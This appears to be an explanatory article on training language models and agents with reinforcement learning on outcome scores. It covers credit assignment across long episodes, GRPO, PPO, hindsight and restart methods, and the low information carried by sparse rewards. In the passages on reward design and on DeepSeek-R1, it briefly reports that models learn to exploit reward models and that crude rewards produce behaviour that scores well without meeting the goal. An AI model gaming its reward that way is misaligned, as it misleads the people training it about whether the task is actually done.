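# Why reinforcement learning is hard to manage when the goal is defined only by judged outcomes

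## What does it mean to train a model on judged outcomes?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program attempts a task and receives a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more common. Many of the method's early successes came in games, where the score is part of the task, such as the result of a chess game or the points in a video game. Since about 2022, developers have also made reinforcement learning a standard part of training large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Much of what people want from those systems has no built-in score, so someone or something has to judge the result.

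Training on judged outcomes has produced helpful assistants and strong mathematical reasoners. It is also hard to control, partly because a single judgement at the end of a long task gives little information about what happened along the way.

### An agent that makes sixty decisions

Suppose an AI agent, a language model that can use tools, has to repair a broken program. It reads files, looks for the fault, edits code, runs the program and reads the error messages. It stops after 60 such decisions. Tests that the agent has never seen then run on the edited program and return a single grade, 1 if the repair works and 0 otherwise.

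In reinforcement learning, the model is called the *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action in each situation. Opening a file or running the program is an *action*. One complete attempt, from the bug report to the grade, is an *episode*, and the number of actions in it is the *horizon* (here, H = 60). The grade is the *reward*. It is an *outcome reward* because it covers the whole episode and arrives only at the end. The *judge* is whatever produces the grade, which is a test suite in this example but can also be a person or another model.

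The example is close to real practice. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) treats software engineering as a sequence of decisions like this, with actions that include file edits, test runs and version-control operations. Zhang's survey of 69 papers, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), cites one set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, in which agents averaged about 64 turns. The grade doesn't have to be all-or-nothing, and *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) also presents a softer version in which the reward is the fraction of tests passed. A repair that passes 19 of 20 tests earns 0.95 under the softer rule and nothing under the strict one, but the softer rule also gives partial credit to repairs whose whole approach is wrong.

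Two more terms describe how an attempt is going before the grade arrives. The *value* of a situation is the average score the policy would get by carrying on from there. Suppose that by decision 21 the agent has found the faulty function and succeeds half the time from that point, so the value is 0.5. Three times out of four it reruns the failing test to confirm the fault, and then succeeds 60% of the time. Otherwise it rewrites a neighbouring file, and then succeeds 20% of the time. The *advantage* of an action is the average score after taking it minus the value of the situation in which it was taken, so rerunning the test has an advantage of +0.1 and rewriting the neighbouring file has one of −0.3. The reward at decision 21 is zero in both cases. A trainer would like to know the value and advantage but can't observe them directly, and the training algorithm can only estimate them from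 many attempts.

### The policy-gradient rule

The basic method for turning scores into changes in the model is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out for neural networks. In the notation used for language models today it reads:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,(R-b)\right]$$

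Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and J(θ) for its average score. The term π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ in situation sₜ, and its gradient is the direction in which to move θ to make that action more likely. R is the score of the episode, and b is a baseline, typically the average score. Training this way makes every action in an episode somewhat more likely if the episode scored above average, and somewhat less likely if it scored below.

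Suppose the repair agent succeeds in 30 attempts out of 100, so that b = 0.3. Each of the 60 actions in a successful attempt gets a push of weight +0.7, and each of the 60 in a failed attempt gets −0.3. An action that occurs at the same rate in successes and failures gets 30 pushes of +0.7 for every 70 of −0.3, and these cancel. An action that is more common in successes gets a net positive push. REINFORCE therefore works by correlating variations in local behaviour with variations in the overall result, as Williams pointed out, and it uses no other information about which actions caused a success.

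The rule's derivation shows why it suits judged outcomes so well. OpenAI's *Part 3*, the policy-optimisation chapter of its Spinning Up course, gives it in a few lines. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of the policy's actions and the probabilities of the environment's responses to them. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms do not depend on θ, so their gradient is zero and only the terms for the policy's actions remain. The score then enters as a multiplier. The algorithm therefore needs only a number from the judge, not a formula for the judge or an account of how it reached its verdict, so the judge can be a person or a program.

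Williams proved that the average update points in a direction that raises the expected score, even when an episode has many steps and a single reward at the end. Individual updates can still be far off, and Williams noted that even simple versions of the algorithm have some chance of settling on an inferior action. The version for long episodes was "especially slow" in simulations, which Williams attributed to the way it spreads credit or blame evenly over all earlier steps.

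Modern methods keep the rule and refine the baseline. A good baseline reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average. PPO, the algorithm behind the first instruction-following chatbots, trains a second network to estimate the value of each situation. GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its reasoning models, drops that network. It samples a group of attempts at the same question, subtracts the group's mean score from each attempt's score, and divides by the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, applied uniformly to the whole attempt.

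### How a language model fits the picture

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one, so it is already a policy before reinforcement learning begins. When it answers a question in one go, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the episode ends with the answer. Nothing outside the model intervenes between tokens. In the course notes *Reward Learning*, Liu calls this setup a decision process "in a degenerate but useful sense".

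For an agent, the more natural unit is the turn: everything the model writes before a tool or a user responds. The environment also affects what happens, since a command can fail or a web page can change, and the agent sees only some of what matters. Zhang therefore describes answers at the level of tokens and agent tasks at the level of turns, with tokens nested inside each turn. The number of decisions depends heavily on which unit is used. In the SWE-bench set-up with 64 turns, an attempt used about 131,000 tokens, or about 2,000 per turn. At that rate, the repair agent's 60 decisions would take more than 100,000 tokens.

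The complete answer can also be treated as a single action. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes this view by its usual name, a bandit problem, after the slot machine that pays out once per pull. For the plain REINFORCE rule, it makes no difference whether the action is a token or the whole answer, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and one score multiplies that sum either way. The choice matters when a method tries to give different tokens or turns different shares of the score.

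### Goals written as formulas and goals given by evaluation

For some tasks, a programmer can write down the reward. The standard simulated-robot tasks compute it from distances, positions and velocities, with a penalty for straining the motors. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) consider a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and it is not clear how to construct one. A rough approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what the programmer wanted. They propose letting people evaluate the robot's behaviour and defining the goal by those evaluations.

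Their best-known demonstration is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip that looked more like a backflip. A second network learned to predict those choices, and its predictions supplied the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning. The person kept comparing new clips as the robot improved. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, the robot had learned to flip, land upright and flip again. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot meanwhile accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience.

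OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick. The function multiplies the robot's backward rotation by one plus three small bonuses: 0.3 times its height, 0.1 times a measure of how hard the joints are working, and 0.05 times its backward speed. It worked, but OpenAI judged the resulting flip "a lot less elegant". The formula has no term for a clean landing, which a person comparing clips can take into account without expressing it as a number.

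This evidence is informal, because the researchers judged both the clips and the elegance of the result themselves. Their tests on tasks with a known reward are stronger evidence, since the learner never saw that reward and outside contractors supplied most of the feedback. With 700 comparisons, the method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight simulated-robot tasks. Results on seven Atari video games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed, and they show that human judgement can be a worse or a better source of reward than the official score. On Qbert the program failed to clear the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. On the driving game Enduro it beat a standard algorithm trained on the real score, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking other cars.

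The case for evaluation is even stronger with language, because nobody has a formula for a helpful answer. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on the subject, Lambert adds the practical reason that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier for both people and AI models than writing a good one. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) list this asymmetry among the method's main advantages in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

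The distinction between a formula and an evaluation is not sharp. The test suite that grades the repair agent is a program, and it always gives the same code the same grade. But the developers want a correct program, and the tests check only the cases that someone thought to include. An answer key for a mathematics problem comes closer to measuring the goal, though faulty reasoning can still produce a correct final answer.

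### From short answers to long tasks

Language-model training has moved through three stages, each with longer episodes than the last. The first stage was chat answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT received a customer's prompt and wrote a response, and the episode ended when a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, gave that response a single score. Zhang puts the typical length at about 500 tokens. Human raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from, 85% of the time, although supervised training on human-written examples contributed to that gain.

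The next stage was training models to reason. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a model called R1-Zero on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. A verifier, a program that checks results, compared the final answer with a key or ran the code against test cases. The reward depended only on this check and a bonus for correct formatting, so the model could reason in any way. DeepSeek-AI avoided reward models for these tasks because it had seen that models in large training runs learn to exploit reward models. The run lasted 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for about 5.3 million scored attempts. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

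R1-Zero's answers also grew longer during training, without any instruction to do so, and partway through the developers raised the length limit from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. The horizon in this kind of training therefore partly depends on the training itself. Zhang gives a range from about 500 tokens for easy problems to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics.

The third stage is agent tasks. Zhang puts these at 10 to 100 or more turns and 100,000 to a million tokens in total, still with one reward at the end. Individual recipes vary, and *ASTRA* (2026), for example, allows up to 32 turns per episode. Developers want agents to do even longer tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 20 large software and technical tasks on which a single attempt averages 27.2 million tokens. It tests finished agents rather than training them, but it suggests that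 horizons will keep getting longer.

Developers still use the older stages alongside the newer ones. The final DeepSeek-R1 model, for example, went through a further round of reinforcement learning that combined verifiers for reasoning problems with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The biggest change is in the number of actions per judgement. An agent task of a million tokens is 2,000 times as long as a chat answer of 500 tokens, but it may still receive only a single score.

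Developers who train models on judged outcomes face three difficulties, often together: long chains of action, rare and late feedback, and imperfect judges. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that in long software tasks, successful attempts are scarce and one minor error can invalidate an entire attempt. The final grade in these tasks is also only as good as the tests used to assign it.

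## Which of many actions earned the final score?

When the repair agent passes its tests, it gets a single score for all 60 of its actions. A few of them helped find and fix the fault, many made no difference, and one or two may have made the job harder. Working out which actions caused the score is the problem of *credit assignment*.

Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a trainer rewarding a machine for its choices. Learning is easy when the machine has only one choice to make, such as turning left or right. After each reward, it moves the probability of the choice it made a fixed fraction of the way towards 1. The trainer only has to recognise success and doesn't need to know how to solve the task. Judged outcomes appeal today for the same reason. In a complex task, though, Minsky saw "a serious difficulty" in dividing the credit for a success among the many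 decisions behind it. He suggested rewarding partial goals along the way and training on easy problems before hard ones. Rewarding partial goals requires someone to define progress, and many recent methods for language models are designed to learn more from the final score instead.

### One score for sixty decisions

Written as a formula, the weight that GRPO gives to attempt i in a group of G is

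$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where R is the score of an attempt. Nothing in the formula refers to a particular action. In a group with 4 successful repairs out of 16, all 240 decisions in the successful attempts therefore get the same +1.73, and all 720 decisions in the failed ones the same −0.58. (If all 16 fail, there is nothing to compare and the group teaches the model nothing.)

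Suppose one of the failed attempts found the fault by decision 21, had a correct fix by decision 40 and then broke it at decision 57 with careless tidying. The 59 sensible decisions get the same −0.58 as the careless one. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem that, with one final score and no discounting, GRPO gives identical credit to every token in an attempt, including filler. *Every Step Counts* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, notes that a step whose removal would not change the answer is still reinforced whenever the attempt succeeds.

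Both results are about a single attempt. Over many attempts, the updates that make a useless step more likely and those that make it less likely cancel out, as they do in REINFORCE, so uniform credit is right on average but noisy. Its efficiency depends on how many attempts it takes to average out the noise.

### How many attempts it takes to see one decision's effect

Suppose the agent can reproduce the bug before it edits any code, or skip that step, and does each half the time. Reproducing the bug raises the chance of a successful repair from 40% to 60%, which is a large effect for one decision out of 60. In N attempts, about N/2 fall on each side, and the difference between the two observed success rates has a standard error of

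$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{N/2}+\frac{0.4\times0.6}{N/2}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.96}{N}}$$

With N = 96 attempts, the effect of 0.2 equals two standard errors, the usual threshold for taking a difference seriously. Even then, the measured difference would fall below the threshold in half of all experiments.

That calculation also assumes that someone already suspects this decision. If all 60 decisions are candidates and the other 59 are irrelevant, two or three of the 59 will pass the two-standard-error threshold by luck. Keeping the chance of any false alarm to 5% means raising the threshold to about 3.3 standard errors, which takes about 270 attempts. The number of attempts grows with the inverse square of the effect, so halving the effect, to a move from 45% to 55%, roughly quadruples the attempts needed, to about 400 for a single suspected decision and 1,100 for all 60 candidates.

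A training algorithm adjusts the model after every group of attempts, whether or not the difference in scores is statistically significant. With 16 attempts split evenly between the two options, the update to the useful decision goes the wrong way in 14% of groups and is zero in another 14%. The irrelevant decisions get random updates of about the same size. Over many groups, the random updates mostly cancel and the useful ones add up, so training works, but slowly.

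Longer tasks make the problem worse. Zhang roughly estimates that a 100-turn task gives 100 times less signal relative to noise per action, but warns that no universal multiplier exists. Adding irrelevant decisions to the repair task only raises the threshold. The problem worsens more when success depends on many decisions, because each one then has a smaller effect. If 60 independent either-or choices all matter equally, none of them can shift the chance of success by more than about 13 percentage points, since the squares of their effects cannot add up to more than 1. An effect of that size needs at least about 240 attempts to reach two standard errors, and that minimum grows in proportion to the number of choices.

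Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if every attempt reaches the same choice. After the first few steps, two attempts at a repair have usually opened different files and made different edits.

### Predicting the score before it arrives

The oldest remedy is discounting. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, an action's share of the final score shrinks by 5% for every step between the action and the end. Decision 60 gets full credit, decision 21 gets about 13%, and decision 1 gets 5%. This removes much of the noise from early decisions, but it relies on the assumption that late actions matter more. If decision 21 determined whether the repair worked, it gets only about a seventh of the credit it should.

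The predictions of a *value function*, the second network in PPO (often called a critic), allow a less arbitrary correction. In the repair example, the value at decision 21 was 0.5, and it rose to 0.6 when the agent reran the failing test. PPO turns such predictions into credit with a formula called generalised advantage estimation:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

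V is the prediction and r is the reward at a step, which is zero until the last one. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later steps count toward the credit. For simplicity, we use γ = 1. With λ = 0, the credit for rerunning the test is the change in the prediction, 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1. The 39 later decisions add no noise, but any error in the predictions causes an error in the credit that more attempts won't average away, which statisticians call bias.

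With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave the final score minus 0.5. Rerunning the test is then credited with +0.5 if the attempt succeeds, which happens 60% of the time, and −0.5 if it fails. The average is still +0.1, so the bias is gone, but each single estimate is five times the size of that average. Values of λ between 0 and 1 accept some bias in exchange for less variance.

The trade is worthwhile only if the predictions are good. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, checked PPO's value network on two standard tests for language agents, the text-based household simulator ALFWorld and the simulated online shop WebShop. They stopped attempts partway, sampled several possible next actions and played each one out several times to see which did best. The value network often ranked the actions correctly near the end of a task, but its rankings were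 close to chance far from the end. Predictions were therefore least useful for early decisions, where the noise from later events is greatest. Their proposed remedy adds a direct prediction of eventual success, counts the change in that prediction as credit, and reduces its influence when recent predictions have been poor. It raised success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points across five benchmarks.

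RUDDER, a method from 2019, trains a model to forecast the final score from a partial record of the attempt, then gives each change in the forecast as a reward at the step where it occurred. These rewards add up to the total change in the forecast, so the method moves reward earlier without adding any. But the forecast can also change because an action reveals information. Suppose the agent fixes the program at decision 40 and runs the tests at decision 41. The forecast may rise only when the tests pass, in which case the reward goes to running the tests rather than to the fix. Over many attempts, drops in the forecast after failed tests should offset this if the forecasts are accurate.

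### Restarting from the middle of an attempt

A developer can estimate the value of a situation by having the model continue from it, instead of training a network to predict the score. VinePPO, a 2025 method for mathematical reasoning, has the model finish a written solution several times from each of several points between steps, then averages the scores for each point. A step's credit is the change in that average from before the step to after it.

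The estimates are unbiased, but precise ones take many continuations. In the repair example, rewriting the neighbouring file lowers the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.2. With about 18 continuations from before the action and 18 from after it, that drop equals two standard errors. Rerunning the test raises the chance by only 0.1, so reaching two standard errors takes nearly 200 continuations on each side. Checking all 60 decisions, with eight continuations from before each, adds 14,640 decisions, which is 244 times the length of the original attempt.

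Several methods therefore check fewer points. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes SPO, which divides an attempt into segments and gives each segment its own credit, and TreeRPO, which grows a tree of continuations from intermediate points in the reasoning. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, go further and test only one short segment of a successful attempt. Their method, PROVER, works in three steps:

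1. A language model compares a successful attempt with failed ones from the same group and picks the turns that seem to have made the difference.
2. The system restores the environment to its state just before those turns and just after them, and lets the current policy finish the task several times from each.
3. If the success rate is higher from the later point, the difference goes on top of the ordinary GRPO weight for those turns.

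The language model decides only where to look, and the amount of credit comes from real outcomes. Jung and colleagues tested PROVER on ALFWorld, WebShop and a search task, using Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 4 billion parameters. In relative terms, its average score was 9.9% higher than GRPO's with the smaller model and 7.1% higher with the larger one. It also beat a version of GRPO given the same number of extra attempts, so the gain doesn't come from extra computing alone.

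In the third step, luck can only add credit, because PROVER keeps positive differences and ignores negative ones. With eight continuations from each point and a success rate near 50%, a segment that contributes nothing would still earn an average bonus of about 0.1 before scaling, as much as rerunning the test deserves.

### Comparing attempts that reach the same state

Restarts are unnecessary if several attempts happen to pass through the same situation. GiGPO, another 2025 method, searches a group of attempts for steps where the agent saw the same observation, such as the same room in ALFWorld or the same product page in WebShop. It then compares the discounted final scores that followed each action at those steps and adds the result to the usual GRPO weight. This requires no extra attempts or second network.

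The method depends on situations recurring, which they do in a small simulated house but much less in a large codebase that every attempt edits differently. Many comparisons also involve only a handful of attempts. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) points out that a rare action followed by a lucky success can then get far too much credit.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats whole-attempt credit and same-state credit as flawed estimates and adjusts the mix of the two for each decision. Its method, GACA, gives same-state credit more weight when the model's response was surprising, meaning that the model had given it a low probability compared with the other responses in the attempt. Same-state credit gets 75% of the weight for a response of average surprise and 100% for one at least twice as surprising.

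On ALFWorld, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 85.9% success when trained with whole-attempt credit alone and 84.6% with same-state credit alone. The best fixed mixture reached 93.1%, and GACA reached 96.9%. When the researchers shuffled GACA's weights among the decisions of each attempt, success fell to 88.5%. The benefit therefore seems to come from matching the weights to the right decisions, but the researchers trained only one GACA model of each size, so luck in training could explain part of the gap.

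### Scoring actions in hindsight

Hindsight methods work out how much an action helped by comparing how likely it was overall with how likely it was given that the attempt succeeded. At decision 21, the repair agent reruns the test 75% of the time, but among attempts that go on to succeed, the share is 90%. The ratio of the two, 1.2, equals the success rate after rerunning the test divided by the success rate before the decision, 0.6/0.5. For rewriting the neighbouring file, the share falls from 25% to 10%, so the ratio is 0.4.

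Counting those shares directly would take many attempts through the same state. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead use the model to estimate them. After an attempt ends, their method, HCAPO, adds the successful outcome to the model's prompt and measures the probability the model now assigns to each action it took. Actions with a higher probability get more of the credit. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, HCAPO reached success rates of 91.4% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO.

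Chakrabarti and Indurthi note that HCAPO departs from the theory by dividing each hindsight score by the average hindsight score in the attempt, without measuring how probable the action was beforehand. A routine action, such as listing the files in a folder, can therefore score well only because it was already likely. Their own method, RELACE, scores every action with and without knowledge of the outcome and uses the ratio of the two scores. They call this ratio a measure of relevance, not of causal contribution. The actions a language model associates with success may differ from those that made the attempt succeed.

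*Self-Credit* (2026) identifies which earlier actions mattered by using the summaries an agent writes when its record grows too long to keep in full. In these summaries, the agent cites the turns it considers critical. The method compares the cited actions across successful and failed attempts, then gives them extra weight. It outperformed the strongest competing methods on difficult search and research tasks.

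### When the log cannot settle the question

More data reduces all the difficulties described so far. But Zhang proves that when the only evidence is a text log of situations, actions and scores, more data may not help at all, and it can remain impossible to tell even whether an action raised or lowered the score.

The proof compares two possible worlds, which the repair agent can illustrate. The agent works on machine A half the time and machine B the other half, but the log doesn't record which. The agent always clears a cache before testing on machine A and never does on machine B. Every attempt succeeds.

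In one possible world, the repair on machine A would have failed without clearing the cache, while on machine B clearing it would have made no difference. Clearing the cache therefore raises the chance of success by 0.5, averaged over the two machines. In the other world, machine A would have been fine either way, but clearing the cache on machine B would have broken the program, so clearing it lowers the average chance of success by 0.5. Both worlds produce the same log, so no method that uses only the log can determine whether clearing the cache helps or hurts.

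The example works because a hidden fact, the machine, influences both the agent's choice and the result. That can't happen if the model chooses at random, with probabilities that depend only on text in the log. Enough fresh attempts will then show whether the choice helps or hurts. Plain GRPO learns from fresh attempts of this kind, so it is slow but not misleading in this way. The problem is more serious for methods that assign credit afterwards from a record, especially if the record omits something the agent saw. It also affects same-state comparisons, because two attempts can reach the same screen through different histories, which influence what the agent does next.

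Zhang also proves that if a developer restores the exact situation before an action and then runs both that action and an alternative under the same conditions, the average difference in score is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect. This is the strongest argument for restarts, but restoring the exact situation is difficult even for plain text. Feeding the earlier text back into a model doesn't recreate the model's exact internal state, so repeated restarts can differ slightly for reasons unrelated to the action.

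### Why agent tasks are harder than single answers

Restarting a mathematical solution takes little more computation than generating the new text, and the text contains nearly everything that matters. Agent tasks often lack both advantages. A web page may have changed since the last visit, a request to an outside service may time out, and a person in the conversation can't answer the same question again as if for the first time. Where a restart is possible, Zhang says that resetting a simulated computer or browser can take anywhere from seconds to minutes.

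An agent also sees only part of its surroundings. For example, it sees the answer to a database query but not the rest of the database. A choice that looks wrong afterwards may have been the best one given what the agent knew, and a search that finds nothing may still have been worth making. Most existing methods don't distinguish failures caused by bad decisions from failures caused by missing information.

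The actions also differ more from one another. Within one attempt, an agent makes plans, picks tools, writes code, recovers from errors and formats its output. Most of this is routine and a few choices decide the result, but it is often impossible to tell which ones until the attempt is over. Having a judge score each step is of limited help because, although a judge can often check a line of algebra in isolation, the quality of a search query depends on what it returns.

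Zhang describes experiments with a system called RAGEN in which agents trained on whole-attempt scores settled into repeating the same safe actions. The RAGEN researchers call this an "echo trap" and attribute it to credit too noisy to separate productive actions from redundant ones. This result comes from one study and may not hold generally.

### How strong the published evidence is

Researchers now commonly test these methods on ALFWorld and WebShop. The table gives success rates reported for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters.

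| Method | Source of the credit | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Final score, the same for every action | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| GiGPO | Adds a comparison of attempts in the same state | 86.7% | 67.4% |
| HCAPO | Adds the model's view of each action once it knows the outcome | 87.0% | 68.5% |
| RELACE | Compares that view with the view beforehand, within same-state groups | 96.4% | 79.4% |
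| GACA | Mixes whole-attempt and same-state credit for each decision | 96.9% | 81.0% |

Separate research groups report large gains over GRPO, but how the other methods rank is much less certain, because most of these papers copy competing methods' scores from earlier publications instead of rerunning the methods. GiGPO's success rate on ALFWorld with this model size ranges from about 86% to 93% across papers, depending on the training software and settings. In the GACA experiments, whole-attempt credit alone, which is close to plain GRPO, reached 85.9%. That is 13 points above the usual GRPO figure, a difference about as large as the published gap between GRPO and GiGPO. Both tests are also short for current agents, with limits of 50 steps in ALFWorld and usually 15 in WebShop.

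Assigning credit more finely can also lower scores. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) weights each token by how strongly the final answer depends on it. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, plain GRPO scored 75.8% and the best version of the method scored 78.1%. A version that only reduced the weight of unimportant tokens fell to 70.1%, and one that only boosted important tokens became unstable and ended at 61.3%. With the extra calculation, each training update took 1.4 times as long per token using a quick estimate of importance, and 4.2 times as long using a more faithful one.

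Zhang audited 42 of the survey's papers in detail. Forty compare their method with one that scores whole attempts, and 39 test what happens without the new credit rule. Only 19 keep the model, data and computing budget fully equal in the comparison, and another 21 do so in part. Ten repeat the training run to see how much results vary by chance, and half report no measure of uncertainty. The 42 papers are not a random sample of the field, but an improvement of two or three points from a single training run is weak evidence in any case.

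The audit does not settle whether a fixed amount of computation is better used to assign precise credit for a few attempts or crude credit for many. Zhang found no paper that answers this systematically, and conjectures that precise credit becomes worth the extra computation as tasks get longer. PROVER outperformed GRPO with an equal number of attempts, which supports that conjecture, but so far only for models of up to 4 billion parameters.

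## How much can a model learn when success is rare and each attempt gets one score?

Every method of assigning credit compares successful attempts with failed ones. The repair agent produced both, succeeding in 30 of 100 attempts. On a longer or harder task, it may almost never succeed, so nearly every attempt scores zero. Researchers call this a *sparse reward*.

### How success shrinks with length

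Suppose a repair takes 60 correct decisions in a row, and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It succeeds in 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, of its attempts. Over 60 decisions, a small change in the agent's reliability on each one makes a large difference to its success rate.

| Reliability per decision | Successful attempts | Groups of 16 in which every attempt fails | Information per score |
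|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 55% | under 0.001% | 0.99 bits |
| 95% | 4.6% | 47% | 0.27 bits |
| 90% | 0.18% | 97% | 0.019 bits |

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the problems a model most needs to learn from are also the most likely to produce such groups.

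A developer can sample more attempts, but a 95% chance of at least one success requires 64 attempts at the 4.6% success rate and about 1,670 at the 0.18% rate. If each attempt uses 120,000 tokens, 1,670 attempts use about 200 million tokens on a single problem. When one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds, GRPO gives every action in that attempt a weight of +3.87.

The table underestimates how often real agents succeed, because they can notice and undo some of their mistakes, so one wrong decision in 60 doesn't always ruin an attempt. But the model still has to find its first successes by itself, which is called *exploration*. A language model explores only through the randomness with which it picks tokens, and training reduces that randomness. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model before and after reinforcement learning on competition mathematics.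 Sixteen answers to the same problem began in 15.6 different ways on average before training and in 3.2 ways afterwards.

### How much information a score carries

The last column of the table measures how much a score tells the trainer. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail score carries on average

$$h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. The maximum is 1 bit, at a success rate of 50%. A score that is almost certain to be zero carries almost nothing, because the trainer could have guessed it.

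Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, provides more information when the model is less likely to be right. Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1 in 100,000. Showing it the correct token conveys log₂(100,000), or 16.6 bits. Letting it guess and marking the guess right or wrong conveys 0.00018 bits on average. The two methods convey the same amount of information at a success rate of 50%, and above that marking conveys more. But if each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes a similar amount of computing, as scaling laws suggest, a model that learns from marks and starts at 1 in 100,000 spends most of its training at success rates where they convey almost no information.

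The form of the policy-gradient update also limits how much the model can learn from each attempt. In *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from Thinking Machines, John Schulman separates the REINFORCE update into a direction, which depends only on what the model did, and a multiplier. The reward affects only the multiplier, so the update can't carry more information about the reward than that one number does. Partial credit raises the limit slightly. A repair scored by how many of 20 tests it passes has 21 possible scores, which carry at most 4.4 bits.

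Schulman's team tested the argument with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's original weights and trains a small add-on to each weight matrix. Each add-on is the product of two thin matrices, and its *rank* sets how thin they are. In supervised training, low-rank add-ons fell behind once the data exceeded their capacity. In reinforcement learning, add-ons of rank 1, the smallest possible, matched training the whole model. The main experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each. At 1 bit per attempt, the run supplied at most 320,000 bits, while the rank-1 version of LoRA had 3 million adjustable numbers.

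This result is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it, because a small add-on would also be enough if the model needed only a simple change. Schulman also limits the claim of 1 bit per episode to policy-gradient methods. An agent that learned to predict what its tools would return, for example, could learn much more from the same episode.

### A thousand to a million times less per unit of computing

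Reinforcement learning compares even worse with pretraining when episodes are long, because the model has to generate a whole episode to get each score. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, estimates that a model gets between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training from reinforcement learning than from pretraining.

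Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A trained model can already predict most text fairly well, so Ord estimates that each token provides only about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining. A reasoning problem with a 10,000-token answer provides less than 1 bit in total, or less than 0.0001 bits per token. An agent task of a million tokens provides less than a millionth of a bit per token. The repair agent, with 0.27 bits per 120,000 tokens, would get about 1.3 million times less information per token than pretraining.

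Ord checks the figure of 3 bits by dividing the storage that GPT-4's parameters take up by the number of tokens it trained on. The result, based on rough estimates of both, is again about 3 bits per token. This check is weak because a network can't use all of its storage. Thinking Machines cites earlier work in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, which would leave GPT-4 room for only 0.2 bits per token. Pretraining would still be ahead by a factor of 2,000 for the reasoning problem and 200,000 for the agent task.

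Ord stresses that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether a repair worked nearly always helps a model learn to repair programs, while much of the information in web text is of little use to anyone.

### Why the training works anyway

Reinforcement learning often takes a language model from barely managing a task to doing it reliably within a few hundred or a few thousand updates. Gains sometimes appear after ten updates, and pretraining achieves nothing comparable in that many. Any account of learning based on how much information the model receives has to explain this speed.

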